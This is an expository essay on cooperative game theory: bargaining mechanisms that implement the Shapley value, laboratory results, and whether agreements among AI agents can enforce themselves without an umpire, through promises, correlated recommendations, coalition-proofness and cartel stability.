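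In Faruk Gul's 1989 mechanism, agents meet only in pairs, and one offers to buy the other's resources. If agent 1 buys out agent 2, it controls both agents' resources and goes on to bargain with agent 3. Agents value later payoffs less than immediate ones. Gul also used stationary subgame perfect equilibrium, and his result covers only equilibria in which every meeting ends in immediate agreement. In these equilibria, payoffs approach the Shapley value as the loss from delay approaches zero.

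### The cost of one mistaken rejection

The equilibrium in the bidding mechanism requires agents 2 and 3 to accept 15 when they could get 15 by refusing. In theory this is harmless, because if they refused whenever they were indifferent, agent 1 would offer slightly more. Refusal therefore can't be part of an equilibrium as long as the proposer adds something to the coalition.

But suppose agent 2 means to accept but sends the wrong message. Agent 1 has already paid 26 in bids and has to leave. Agents 2 and 3 keep the bids they received and then share 30.

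| | Everyone accepts | One responder refuses by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (proposer) | 40 | −26 |
| Agent 2 | 31 | 31 |
| Agent 3 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **96** | **30** |

The mistake destroys 66, more than two-thirds of the total, and agent 1 bears all of the loss. Agent 2 makes the mistake but loses nothing, so it has no reason to double-check its messages or pay for a more reliable connection. Equilibrium refinements such as proper equilibrium do not protect agent 1, because in them players take more care only over mistakes that lower their own payoffs.

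The example is typical, because a proposer that maximises its own payoff offers each responder just enough to make acceptance no worse than refusal, which leaves responders indifferent. If a responder refuses by mistake, the proposer loses all the value it adds to the others, which is 48 if agent 2 proposes and 36 if agent 3 does.

A proposer that expects mistakes could offer more, so that a responder loses something by refusing. If agent 1 offers 16 instead of 15, it gives up 2 in total, and a responder who refuses now loses 1. Agent 1 then gains 64 from agreement over rejection, instead of 66. If the higher offer cuts the chance of a rejection from 10% to 7%, agent 1 comes out slightly ahead. Whether a potential loss of 1 would reduce rejections this much depends on what causes the mistakes, since an agent that misreads the offer may misread 16 as easily as 15.

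Another remedy is to make exclusion less likely. In Hart and Mas-Colell's mechanism with ρ = 1/2, agent 1 would offer 23 to agent 2 and 20 to agent 3, since each has an even chance of a fresh start after a refusal. Agent 1 keeps 53. After a mistaken refusal it has an even chance of getting 40 or nothing, so it loses 33 on average instead of 66. For any ρ, the expected loss is 66(1 − ρ), and the responders are still indifferent. Raising ρ above 1/2 would reduce the loss further, but Krishna and Serrano's guarantee of a unique equilibrium would then apply only if the agents use stationary strategies.

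Some work in the Nash program does allow for errors. Serrano cites a 2014 model by Matt Van Essen in which the parties make errors in formulating their demands. As the errors become negligible, the equilibrium payoffs approach the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains. This limit helps identify the division rational players would reach, but it doesn't give the frequency of losses, which a proposer that has just lost 66 needs to know.

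### How people play these games

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how the mechanisms perform with players who are not perfectly rational. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compares Hart and Mas-Colell's mechanism, at ρ = 0, with Eyal Winter's 1994 mechanism. Under Winter's rules, players take turns demanding a payoff. As soon as some coalition's worth covers the demands of all its members, the player who has just spoken can form it, and its members leave with what they demanded. Winter's result applies to strictly convex games, in which a player adds more to a coalition the larger it already is. The three-agent example above isn't strictly convex, because agent 2 adds 60 to agent 1 alone but only 48 to agents 1 and 3.

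The experimenters recruited 176 students at Osaka University. Of these, 96 played under Winter's rules and 80 under Hart and Mas-Colell's. Each student played four different four-player games twice, with new partners and a new role every time, and received cash for two rounds picked at random. In the first game, the grand coalition was worth 100 and the Shapley values ranged from about 22 to 30.

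The grand coalition formed in 61.9% of cases under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules and 40.1% under Winter's, although theory predicts that it will always form. (In one game, one player contributed nothing to any coalition, so the experimenters also counted a coalition of the other three as a grand coalition.) Winter's mechanism mostly failed because players settled too early. In 77 of the 176 rounds that did not open with the player who contributed nothing, the first player to speak had left in a smaller coalition before the fourth could make a demand.

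When the grand coalition did form, Winter's rules produced payoffs closer to the Shapley value than Hart and Mas-Colell's did. Under Winter's rules, none of the four average payoffs differed significantly from the Shapley value in three of the four games. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's, at least three of the four averages differed significantly in every game, and payoffs were usually closer to an equal split than to the equilibrium. In three games, proposers claimed between about a third and two-thirds of the advantage that theory gives them, and in the other they claimed essentially none. The further an opening offer was from an equal split, the less likely the others were to accept it.

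These refusals were probably deliberate, since people often turn down offers they consider unfair. The theory also implies that a responder loses nothing on average by refusing the equilibrium offer, whether by mistake or to punish a greedy proposer.

Bidding for the role of proposer reduced the share of the worth that players obtained in two of the same four games, although bids should help by passing the proposer's advantage on to the others in advance. *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared bidding with a random draw among 164 students. In both treatments the responders replied simultaneously, which simplified the original rules. In the two games with the largest sums at stake, players obtained 74.7% and 78.8% of the available worth with bidding, against 85.8% and 87.1% with the draw. The other two games showed no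 significant difference.

Proposers who had won the bidding claimed more for themselves than proposers chosen at random, and the other players rejected their offers more often. Chessa and colleagues suggest that winners may have felt entitled to a larger share, or that the bidding selected the people keenest to exploit the position. Most players bid less in total than the equilibrium amount. In 42 of 640 cases the total was negative, sometimes as low as −300, because the player wanted to avoid becoming the proposer. Low bids made some sense, given how often offers failed. The comparison between treatments is imperfect because responders saw everybody's offers in the treatment without bids but only their own in the treatment with bids. Chessa and colleagues found that this difference had some effect, but not a strong one.

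The same group has since tested looser rules in *An experimental Nash program* (last revised July 2025), where players could make offers or demands and keep adjusting them during the negotiation. The grand coalition formed more often than under either of the structured mechanisms, and players obtained more of the available worth. Whether they bargained with offers or demands made little difference. When they could also chat freely, they chose an equal division more often.

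Chessa and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to the freedom to revise. They also object that the structured rules depend heavily on the order of moves. Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left-hand glove, player 3 owns the only right-hand glove, and a pair is worth 1. Player 3's Shapley value is 2/3, because no pair is possible without its glove. But if player 3 speaks last under Winter's rules, the equilibrium requires it to accept 0. The players receive their Shapley values only on average over all orders.

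Students are an imperfect guide to AI agents, which may calculate better and care less about fairness, or may have picked up human habits from their training data. The finding more likely to apply to AI agents is that the students often failed to agree, even though the experimenters' software would have carried out any agreement they reached.

### What the rules take as enforced

One task of Nash's umpire in these mechanisms is to make the winner pay its bids. If nothing forced agent 1 to pay, it could bid a million, win, pay nothing, offer the others 15 each and keep 66. The others would do the same, and bids would no longer reflect what proposing is worth. Agent 1 also needs to have 26 before the job has earned anything, so an honest agent with an empty account commits an execution error at this stage.

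The umpire must also carry out accepted offers. Once the three agents have earned 96, agent 1 owes the other two 30. If the money has arrived in agent 1's account, agent 1 can keep it and finish with 70 instead of 40. Agents 2 and 3 can foresee this, so an offer of 15 is worth less to them than the 15 they could earn together, provided they can trust each other.

Exclusion after a rejection is harder to enforce, because all three agents would gain by undoing it. When agents 2 and 3 start bargaining over 30, agent 1 is still available, and the three could still earn 96 and share the extra 66. Subgame perfection eliminates threats that no player would want to carry out, but it doesn't eliminate this one, because the exclusion is a rule of the game rather than a player's choice. Without that rule, a responder that expected to readmit agent 1 on better terms would refuse 15, and the calculation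 behind the offers would no longer hold.

The rules need not make exclusion final. Serrano mentions three variants of the bidding mechanism, published by Yuan Ju in 2012, that allow renegotiation after a rejection and still lead to the Shapley value. But somebody has to enforce the terms of the renegotiation. Gul's mechanism relies instead on sales being final. An agent that has sold its resources must let the buyer use them, and when the resource is the agent's own future work, the sale amounts to another promise.

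The rules also keep groups from leaving. Serrano gives an example in which three agents can earn 60 together, agent 1 can earn 54 with either of the others, and agents 2 and 3 can earn nothing without agent 1. The Shapley value is 38 for agent 1 and 11 for each of the others. Agents 1 and 2 get 49 between them, although they could earn 54 by themselves. Hart and Mas-Colell's mechanism gives them no way to leave together.

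An umpire may need information as well as power. In Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure, the proposer may not offer more than the coalition is worth, so whoever applies that rule has to know the worth. Serrano notes that the rules of most such mechanisms depend on the worth function, so a planner who doesn't know that function can't use them, although theorists can often rewrite the rules in terms of physical outcomes.

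All of these tasks concern how to divide the 96, and none of the mechanisms includes the work that earns it as a move. Bargaining ends when everyone has accepted, and the coalition then receives the amount given by the worth function, whether or not each agent would find it worthwhile to do its part of the job.

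## Why a valuable coalition does not hold itself together in a single game

Each agent breaks the agreement in every two-agent game that Chan's recipe produces, not only in Game A. The condition on θ that makes his theorem work requires the payoff from a lone breach, θ + 1, to exceed the a/2 from keeping the agreement.

Larger coalitions have the same problem. If one member of a coalition of s agents switches to "alone" while every agent outside the coalition stays matched, the switch leaves s − 1 partners unmatched and the member gets θ(s − 1) + 1. In the grand coalition of the three parts buyers, with θ = 2, a member that switches gets 5 instead of 3, and each of the other two falls to −6.

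These payoffs are artificial, but no other game that yields the same worths would reward agents for keeping the agreement if the members choose their moves independently. This follows from the definition of implementation.

### The general argument

Suppose a game implements a worth function v under Nash equilibrium. Let S be a coalition of two or more agents in a partition π, and let x be the list of moves that solves the composite game for π. Let π* be the partition formed when S splits into single agents and the other coalitions stay the same.

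1. Under x, the members of S together receive v(S, π), because the game implements v.
2. Suppose that no member could gain by changing its own move alone. The outside coalitions are already playing their best replies, and splitting S changes neither their options nor their payoffs. So x is also a Nash equilibrium of the composite game for π*.
3. All equilibria of that game give the same payoffs, and each member i receives v({i}, π*). Together the members receive the sum of these separate worths.
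4. The moves are the same in both games, so the payoffs are too. Therefore v(S, π) = Σ v({i}, π*), where the sum runs over the members of S.

If the coalition creates value, v(S, π) is larger than that sum, which contradicts step 4. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false, and at least one member gains by breaking the agreement. For the three buyers, an agreement that no buyer wanted to break would have to be worth 0, the sum of their separate worths, but the grand coalition is worth 9.

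In Chan's strictly superadditive games, every member gains by breaking the agreement, because "alone" is strictly dominant for each. In other games, only one member may gain, and changing the plan may only change which member that is. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust game in which agent 1 has already put $1 into agent 2's business and may add another $4. The business quadruples whatever it receives. Agent 2 decides, without seeing agent 1's choice, whether to split the proceeds equally.

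| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Agent 1 holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The only equilibrium gives each agent 4, although the two could get 20 together. If they agree to invest and share, agent 1 has no reason to break the agreement, but agent 2 can get 20 instead of 10 by breaking it. They could also reach a total of 20 by agreeing that agent 1 invests and agent 2 keeps everything, but then agent 1 would not invest.

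Tewolde and colleagues gave this game, a prisoner's dilemma and two other social dilemmas to language models from 2024 and 2025, telling each to maximise its own points. In a single round with no further arrangements, the models obtained about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. The newer models chose the selfish move almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. These results are evidence of how the models respond to payoffs, but they don't test whether models keep promises, because the models had made none.

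The argument requires only that the two totals differ, so it also applies to coalitions that lose by forming. In the three-firm market from earlier, two firms lose by merging. Each partner produces 2 units, half of the merged firm's output, and earns 8. A partner that secretly sold 3 units would earn 9, so even this merger needs an enforcer.

### Private recommendations

Step 2 requires x to be a list of moves that the members could choose independently. A coalition might instead draw its plan at random and tell each member only its own part, which can make a real difference.

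Suppose two agents each pick one of three time slots, arranged in a circle. If they pick the same slot, both get 0. Otherwise, the agent whose slot comes right after the other's gets 2, and the other gets 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick at random, which gives them an average of 1 each, or 2 in total, although they would get 3 in total by picking different slots. No agreement on fixed slots holds, because the agent due to get 1 can move to the free slot and get 2.

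Now suppose a device draws two different slots at random and tells each agent only its own. An agent told to take slot 1 knows that the other is equally likely to be in slot 2 or slot 3. On average it gets 1.5 if it obeys, 0.5 if it moves to slot 2 and 1 if it moves to slot 3. Both agents therefore obey, and the pair obtains its full worth without an enforcer, as long as neither learns the other's slot. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

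The example is not unusual. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) shows that a game's Nash payoffs can all lie close to a single point while its correlated equilibrium payoffs cover a much larger region. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) proves that in almost all games, if three or more agents randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium gives a higher total payoff.

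But recommendations don't help when breaking the agreement is strictly dominant, because an agent does better by breaking it whatever it has learned about the others. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that dominant moves leave the Nash equilibrium as the only correlated equilibrium. So recommendations can't sustain the agreement in game A or in any of Chan's strictly superadditive constructions. Tewolde and colleagues add that non-binding talk doesn't help in such games either, nor does letting one player commit to its move first.

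In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) measure what a group loses when a central body can recommend moves but not enforce them. Their "enforcement value" is the highest total payoff in the game divided by the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium. It is 1 in the slot game, so an enforcer would add nothing. They use a family of prisoner's dilemmas to show that it can be arbitrarily large even with two agents and two moves each.

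### Reactions from the other agents

The argument also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed while one member breaks the agreement. This assumption is right for a single simultaneous game, where nobody sees a breach in time to respond. But a member that leaves openly before the others act has to consider how they will regroup.

In the three-firm market, a cartel of all three earns 36, or 12 each. A firm that leaves openly earns 9 if the other two then separate and 16 if they stay together, so it should leave only if it expects them to stay together. Chan finds the same contrast for firms with different costs. If firms expect a departure to dissolve the cartel completely, some division of the profit always gives every group of firms a reason to stay. If they expect the remaining firms to stay together, no such division exists when there are enough firms, or when there are at least three and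 either demand is high enough or their costs are close enough.

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) models such reactions explicitly, but its agreements are binding. Without an enforcer, a cartel member can cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. If each firm is supposed to sell 2 units, a firm that secretly sells 4 earns 16 while the others keep to the agreement. The threat of dissolving the cartel doesn't deter it, because the others find out only after they have sold their goods.

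### Coalitions that add nothing

Step 4 produces no contradiction if a coalition is worth exactly what its members are worth separately. In that case, the grand coalition always has some agreement that holds, because its members' separate equilibrium already yields the highest possible total and they can agree to play it.

Chan's theorem for weakly superadditive characteristic functions covers such cases. If a = 0 in his two-agent game, the pair gets 0 from either "both keep" or "both break". An agreement to play "both break" would enforce itself, but only because the agents would break anyway. "Both keep" still fails, since a lone breaker gets θ + 1. *A substitute for the classical Neumann--Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* uses the standard term "inessential game" for a game in which no player can profit from forming a coalition.

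Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg describe a particularly robust version. In what they call an enforcement game, one "self-enforcing" outcome has the highest total payoff, and each player can guarantee at least its payoff from that outcome by playing its part in it. Even an intermediary that could organise punishments could not sustain any other outcome, because the total would be lower and some player would get less than it could guarantee alone. The agents therefore need no enforcer, but they also gain nothing by forming the grand coalition.

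### Several equilibria

In game B, "both keep" is an equilibrium with a total of 18, and "both break" is another with a total of 14. The argument therefore fails at step 3, because there is no single separate worth to compare with the pair's 18.

The agreement is worth 4 to the two agents if they would otherwise have taken small jobs, and nothing if they would have written the bid anyway. More generally, when members choose their moves independently in a single game, a self-enforcing agreement can create value only by moving them from one equilibrium to a better one.

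Chan's definition excludes all such cases, and its requirement of a single set of payoffs is demanding. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg call general uniqueness results scarce even for Nash equilibrium. Their examples of games with a unique equilibrium include games with dominant moves, almost all zero-sum games, and certain games in which a single concave function captures every player's incentives. This doesn't establish how many real dealings have several equilibria, but it gives little reason to assume that most have only one.

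Even when a game has several equilibria, the coalition's best outcome may not be among them. Ashlagi and colleagues adapt a game from Aumann with two equilibria in pure strategies. One gives 5 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the other gives them 1 and 5. The highest total comes from a third outcome that gives each agent 4, but either agent could then get 5 by breaking the agreement. The agents can therefore sustain a total of only 6 by themselves, although the coalition's best outcome totals 8. Private recommendations raise the sustainable total to 6⅔ on average.

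Even when the best outcome is an equilibrium, agents may not play it. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, an assurance game like game B. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find and play the better equilibrium, although neither could have gained by exploiting a partner that was playing it.

### Changing the game

If the payoffs allow only one equilibrium and the coalition would add value, a fixed agreement can hold only if the game changes. In game A, the fine for breaking the agreement produces all three possibilities.

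| Fine for breaking | Equilibria of the separate agents | What the pair adds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both break | More than its members' separate worths |
| Between 1 and 4 | Both keep, or both break | No definite amount |
| Above 4 | Both keep | Nothing |

With a fine above 4, the pair is still worth 4, but each agent now earns 2 without any agreement because the enforcer has removed the reason to defect. The value of cooperating is now part of what each agent can expect on its own.

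The agents could use payments instead of fines. Suppose each promises to pay its partner 2 if the partner keeps the agreement. If both keep it, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. If only one agent breaks it, that agent pays 2 and receives no payment, so it gets 1 instead of 3. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) use the same method in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* to make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. A payment that doesn't depend on the partner's move would not work, because the partner would receive it even after breaking the agreement.

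These promises of payment must themselves be binding, because when the payment falls due, the partner has already done its part, and in a single game the other agent gains by not paying. But *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that binding payments don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even if contracts cost nothing and everyone knows the payoffs.

Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a game of chicken. The total payoff is highest if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, which pays them 1 and 2 respectively. But player 1 can commit to paying player 2 a penalty of 20 only in that case. Player 1 will then certainly go straight to avoid the penalty, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets nothing. To prevent such manoeuvres, Geffner and colleagues propose that players commit to payments in small, capped steps and continue only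 while everyone consents.

Repeated dealings also change the game by letting agents respond later to a breach, but the whole series is itself one larger game, so the general argument still applies. If the coalition adds value and keeping the agreement is an equilibrium of the larger game, that game must also have equilibria with different payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues prove that sufficiently long repetition, records of past behaviour, mediators and contracts can each make a better outcome an equilibrium. In the social dilemmas they study, refusing to cooperate under any circumstances remains an equilibrium under each of the four mechanisms, so an agent still needs a reason to expect the others to cooperate.

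## Agreements tested against talk, exit and group deviations

The obvious way for an agent to make its partner expect cooperation is to promise to cooperate. A promise doesn't help in game A, because breaking the agreement is dominant. It seems more useful in game B, the joint bid, where each agent only needs to be more than 7/8 sure that the other will do its half.

### A promise anyone would make

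In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann objects that a promise can't supply this confidence. An agent that has secretly decided to drop the bid and take small jobs does better if its partner keeps the agreement, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. An agent that has decided to write its half also does better if its partner keeps the agreement, because it gets 9 instead of 0. Either agent would therefore promise to keep the agreement. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

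Suppose half of all agents intend to keep the agreement. If every agent promises to keep it, a listener should still put the chance that a given agent intends to do so at one half. A promise would raise that chance to 7/8 only if six in seven of the agents who intend to break the agreement didn't make one, and they have no reason not to.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties of a message about the speaker's plans. The message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed the message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said by someone who wants company at dinner, has both properties. A promise to keep the agreement has neither property in game A, and in game B it is self-committing but not self-signalling.

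Joseph Farrell had already replied to Aumann's argument in 1988. He found it compelling if the speaker chooses its move before its message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if it chooses its move afterwards. An agent that has not yet decided can reason that its partner will believe the promise and write its half of the bid. Keeping the promise then yields 9 and breaking it yields 8, so the agent has no reason to lie. But this reasoning assumes that the partner will believe the promise, which is the point in dispute. Charness regards both views as internally consistent, so the choice between them depends on how players behave.

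### Promises between people

Charness tested the question on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly drawn partner. In most sessions, one member of each pair marked their intended move on a slip of paper. He used three versions of the assurance game, one of them game B with every payoff multiplied by ten, and a prisoner's dilemma for comparison. In the table, "keep" means the move that leads to the better outcome for both.

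| Treatment | Speaker announces "keep" | Speaker then keeps | Both players keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, move before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Promises worked very well when speakers made them before choosing a move, contrary to Aumann's view. Speakers in the prisoner's dilemma broke nine promises in ten, which suggests that people were not simply honouring their written word. Promises worked much less well when speakers chose their move first, as Farrell's reply implies, although in theory a listener who can't see the move has little reason to care when it was chosen. On the most cautious statistical test, Charness couldn't distinguish the results under this reversed order from those with no messages.

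In the version that matches game B, speakers kept 79 of their 89 promises, or 88.8%. Listeners should trust a promise only if speakers keep at least 87.5% of them. Those who trusted were therefore right to do so, but a few more broken promises would have made trust a mistake.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got much worse results from students in Manchester. In both games, the two players typed announcements at the same time and then chose their moves. Each got 1,000 if both kept the agreement. In the first game, a player who broke it got 800 whatever their partner did, so they gained nothing by misleading their partner. In the second, a player who broke it got 900 if their partner kept it and 700 otherwise, which creates the same motive to mislead as in game B and the same 7/8 threshold.

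When both players announced that they would keep, both kept in 137 of 148 cases in the game without a motive to mislead, and in 32 of 130 cases in the game with one. Given how others behaved in the second game, the most profitable policy was to announce "keep" and then break. Announcements raised the share of pairs who reached the good outcome from 5.5% to 18.5%, but they also raised the share in which one player kept and the other broke from 27% to 47%. These figures imply that the average payoff fell slightly, from about 650 to about 640.

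Charness later ran the same payoffs with his own procedure, and both players kept the agreement in 84% of cases. The payoffs therefore don't explain the gap between the two experiments. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that a message on paper may be more credible than one on a computer, or that students in the two cities expected different things of one another, but he reaches no firm conclusion. Among AI agents too, whether an agreement like game B holds may depend on the group's expectations, which nobody can infer from the payoffs.

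Removing the motive to lie doesn't guarantee the better outcome either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which promises were self-signalling. Players mostly kept their agreements, but about half of all announcements were for the safe move, and play settled on the worse equilibrium. Players can also rely on evidence of past conduct instead of words. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with seeing the opponent's previous move, and finds that both improve results but that which helps more depends on the game.

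### When a partner can react to a breach

If a game has several stages, an agreement can include what happens after a breach. The usual test of such an agreement is subgame perfection. Catonini (2019) argues in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning* that this test is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, because it ignores what a breach reveals about the player who committed it. Forward induction means looking for a rational explanation of a player's unexpected move and using it to predict that player's next move.

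In his example, Ann chooses N or S while Bob chooses W or E. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: W | Bob: E |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: N** | 3, 3 | second stage |
| **Ann: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If they choose N and E, they play a second stage.

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: D** | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

Both would like to agree on N and W, which gives them 3 each, but subgame perfection rules this out. The second stage has a single equilibrium, in which both toss a coin and Bob gets 3.5 on average, so he would switch from W to E. The only subgame perfect equilibrium leads to S and E, with 2 each.

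Catonini lets the two agree on N and W, with a threat that Ann will play U if Bob switches. If Ann plays U, Bob gets at most 2 from switching, so he complies if he believes the threat. If he switches anyway, Ann can infer that he didn't believe it and expects D, because a rational Bob who believed it would have stayed with W. If he expects D, he will play L, which gives him 6 instead of 5. Ann's best reply to L is U, the move she threatened. Bob can foresee this, so the agreement holds.

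Catonini calls an agreement credible if players who reason in this way may comply with it, and self-enforcing if they are sure to reach one of the outcomes it prescribes. An agreement may also leave some choices open, which sometimes makes it stronger. In one example, a firm wants to keep a rival out of its market. For some entry costs, it can do so by announcing which technology it will use, without naming a price. If the rival enters anyway, the firm can still work out what a rational entrant who believed the announcement must be planning, and its best reply to that plan is a low price. Announcing the exact price works less well, because no rational entrant who believed the announcement would enter. The firm would then learn little from the rival's entry, and its reasoning would no longer single out the low price.

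All of this assumes that agents interpret a breach as deliberate. Catonini writes that economic decisions can seldom be interpreted as unintentional mistakes, but software agents do make mistakes. If Bob chose E by accident and still believes Ann's threat, he will play R to get 2 instead of 1. Ann then prefers D, which gives her 3 instead of 2. Let m be the probability Ann assigns to an accident. Her expected payoff is 1 + m from U and 3m from D, so she should carry out her threat to play U only if m is below one half.

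### Deviations by groups

Members who can discuss an agreement before making it can also discuss breaking it, and several might gain by deviating together. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore treats Nash equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient for self-enforcement.

Suppose three agents agree to buy from one supplier. A rival supplier with limited stock offers a discount if at least two customers buy from it, so the payoffs depend on how many agents switch.

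| Number that switch | Each agent that switches | Each agent that stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 |
| One | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | – |

"All stay" is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 5 to 0. But two agents that switch together get 6 each, and neither would then switch back alone, because it would get only 3. The original agreement therefore fails if two agents can coordinate a switch.

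In a variant with one number changed, the first supplier responds to a single agent leaving by offering its two remaining customers a deal worth 7 each instead of 3. Two agents can still get 6 each by switching together. But each would do better to stay and get 7 while the other switches, which would leave the partner with 0. Their side agreement is a prisoner's dilemma like game A, so neither can trust the other to carry it out.

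In 1959 Aumann defined a strong Nash equilibrium as one in which no group of players, including all of them together, can make every member better off by jointly changing their moves while the others keep theirs. "All stay" fails this test in both versions. Moreno and Wooders (1996) describe the requirement as too strong, because it rules out agreements on the basis of deviations that would themselves be unstable.

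Bernheim and colleagues proposed coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which counts only self-enforcing deviations. One player's deviation always counts. A pair's deviation counts if neither partner would then gain by departing from it alone. A larger group's deviation counts if no smaller group within it has a further deviation that benefits all its members and passes the same test. "All stay" is coalition-proof when remaining customers get the better deal. With the original payoffs, the only coalition-proof outcome is for all three to switch and get 4 each. All three would prefer to stay and get 5 each, but they can't agree to do so because any two of them would then leave.

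Ismail (2018) notes in *The story of conflict and cooperation* that neither concept guarantees a solution. Even game A has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is "both break" and both agents would gain by moving together to "both keep". The original supplier game has none either, because any two agents can gain by jointly abandoning "all stay", and all three can gain by jointly abandoning "all switch".

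Coalition-proofness avoids the problem in game A, where "both break" passes because the pair's move to "both keep" wouldn't last. With three agents, however, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each agent names one partner. Two agents that name each other earn 3 between them, and the third gets nothing. Each pair splits the 3 into shares of 2 and 1, with the larger share going to agent 1 when paired with agent 2, to agent 2 when paired with agent 3, and to agent 3 when paired with agent 1. If agents 1 and 2 pair up, agent 3 can win over agent 2, which raises agent 2's share from 1 to 2 and agent 3's from 0 to 1. Agent 1 can then win over agent 3 in the same way, and agent 2 can win back agent 1. Neither partner in a new pair would gain by backing out alone, but the excluded agent can always offer one of them a larger share, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium.

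Agreements can be inefficient even when they are binding. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), players exchange proposals until all of them confirm the same one, which then binds them. They may confirm a poor deal because each expects the others to reject a better one. Letting groups coordinate their negotiating strategies sometimes restores efficiency, but sometimes leaves no equilibrium.

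Coalition-proofness also depends on a generous view of talk. In game B it selects "both keep", on the ground that the two agents would agree to leave any worse equilibrium. But this presupposes that each believes the other's promise, which Aumann denies, and Clark and colleagues note that his argument bears on coalition-proofness for this reason. Their players agreed on the better equilibrium 130 times and reached it only 32 times. (Repeated dealings add another kind of group deviation, in which the members jointly call off a punishment.)

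Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, apply the concept to competing firms, among other cases. In the earlier three-firm market, two of the separate firms could cut their sales from 3 units to 2.25 each and raise their profits from 9 to about 10.1 each. But once one had cut, the other would earn more by selling about 3.4 units. The pair's agreement would therefore not hold, so the competitive outcome is coalition-proof. The cartel of all three isn't even a Nash equilibrium, since each firm could profit by secretly selling more than agreed.

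### Leaving the coalition

A firm can also announce that it is leaving the cartel and let the others adjust. The usual test for open exit comes from a 1983 study of price cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors. A coalition is internally stable if no member would be better off outside it, and externally stable if no outsider would be better off inside it, assuming that no other agent joins or leaves. If M(k) is a member's payoff in a coalition of k agents and O(k) is an outsider's payoff, internal stability requires M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and external stability requires O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

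The cartel of three equal-cost firms is not internally stable, because each firm earns 12 inside it and would earn 16 by leaving if the other two stayed together. The cartel of two is not internally stable either, because each member earns 8 and would earn 9 by leaving. By this test, only the fully competitive market is stable.

But the other two would also earn more by separating, which would cut the leaver's profit from 16 to 9. The gain from leaving the cartel of three thus depends on a cartel of two that fails the same test. A firm that anticipates this has reason to stay, provided the other two would separate and could do so before the leaver had made its profit.

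Chan compares two versions of the core, from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz, which differ in the same two expectations. A core is a set of ways to divide the total so that no group would do better by leaving. In the γ-core, a departing group expects everyone else to split into single agents, and in the δ-core, it expects them to stay together as one coalition.

For the three firms, the γ-core consists of every division that gives each firm at least 9. Two firms that left together would earn only 16 in total, less than the 18 they are already guaranteed, so they add no further condition. The equal division gives each firm 12 and is therefore in the γ-core. The δ-core is empty because a division in it would have to give each firm at least 16, or 48 in total, and the cartel has only 36 to divide.

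The gap widens as the number of firms grows. In this market, m separate sellers earn 144/(m + 1)² each. A firm that leaves a cartel of n and faces the rest as a single rival earns 16, while its equal share of the cartel's profit is 36/n, so the δ-core is empty for three or more equal firms. If the cartel dissolves completely, a firm that leaves earns 144/(n + 1)², which is never more than 36/n because (n − 1)² ≥ 0. Larger groups don't gain by leaving the equal division either, so a cartel of any size can hold together if its members expect a departure to cause complete collapse.

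Unequal costs can make the δ-core non-empty, as Chan's results imply. Suppose one firm produces at no cost and the other two pay 5 a unit. Against a united pair of rivals, the low-cost firm would earn about 32.1 and each high-cost firm only about 0.4. These add up to about 33, less than the cartel's total of 36, so the cartel can satisfy every firm, for example by paying 33 to the low-cost firm and 1.5 to each of the others. The high-cost firms stay because they would earn so little outside.

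In 1994, Scott Barrett applied internal and external stability to environmental treaties and called those that pass "self-enforcing". He concluded that such treaties either have few members or add little to what countries would have done anyway. This happens in a simple model where each of ten countries chooses how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, while each member of a treaty with k members cuts k units because it counts the benefit to all members.

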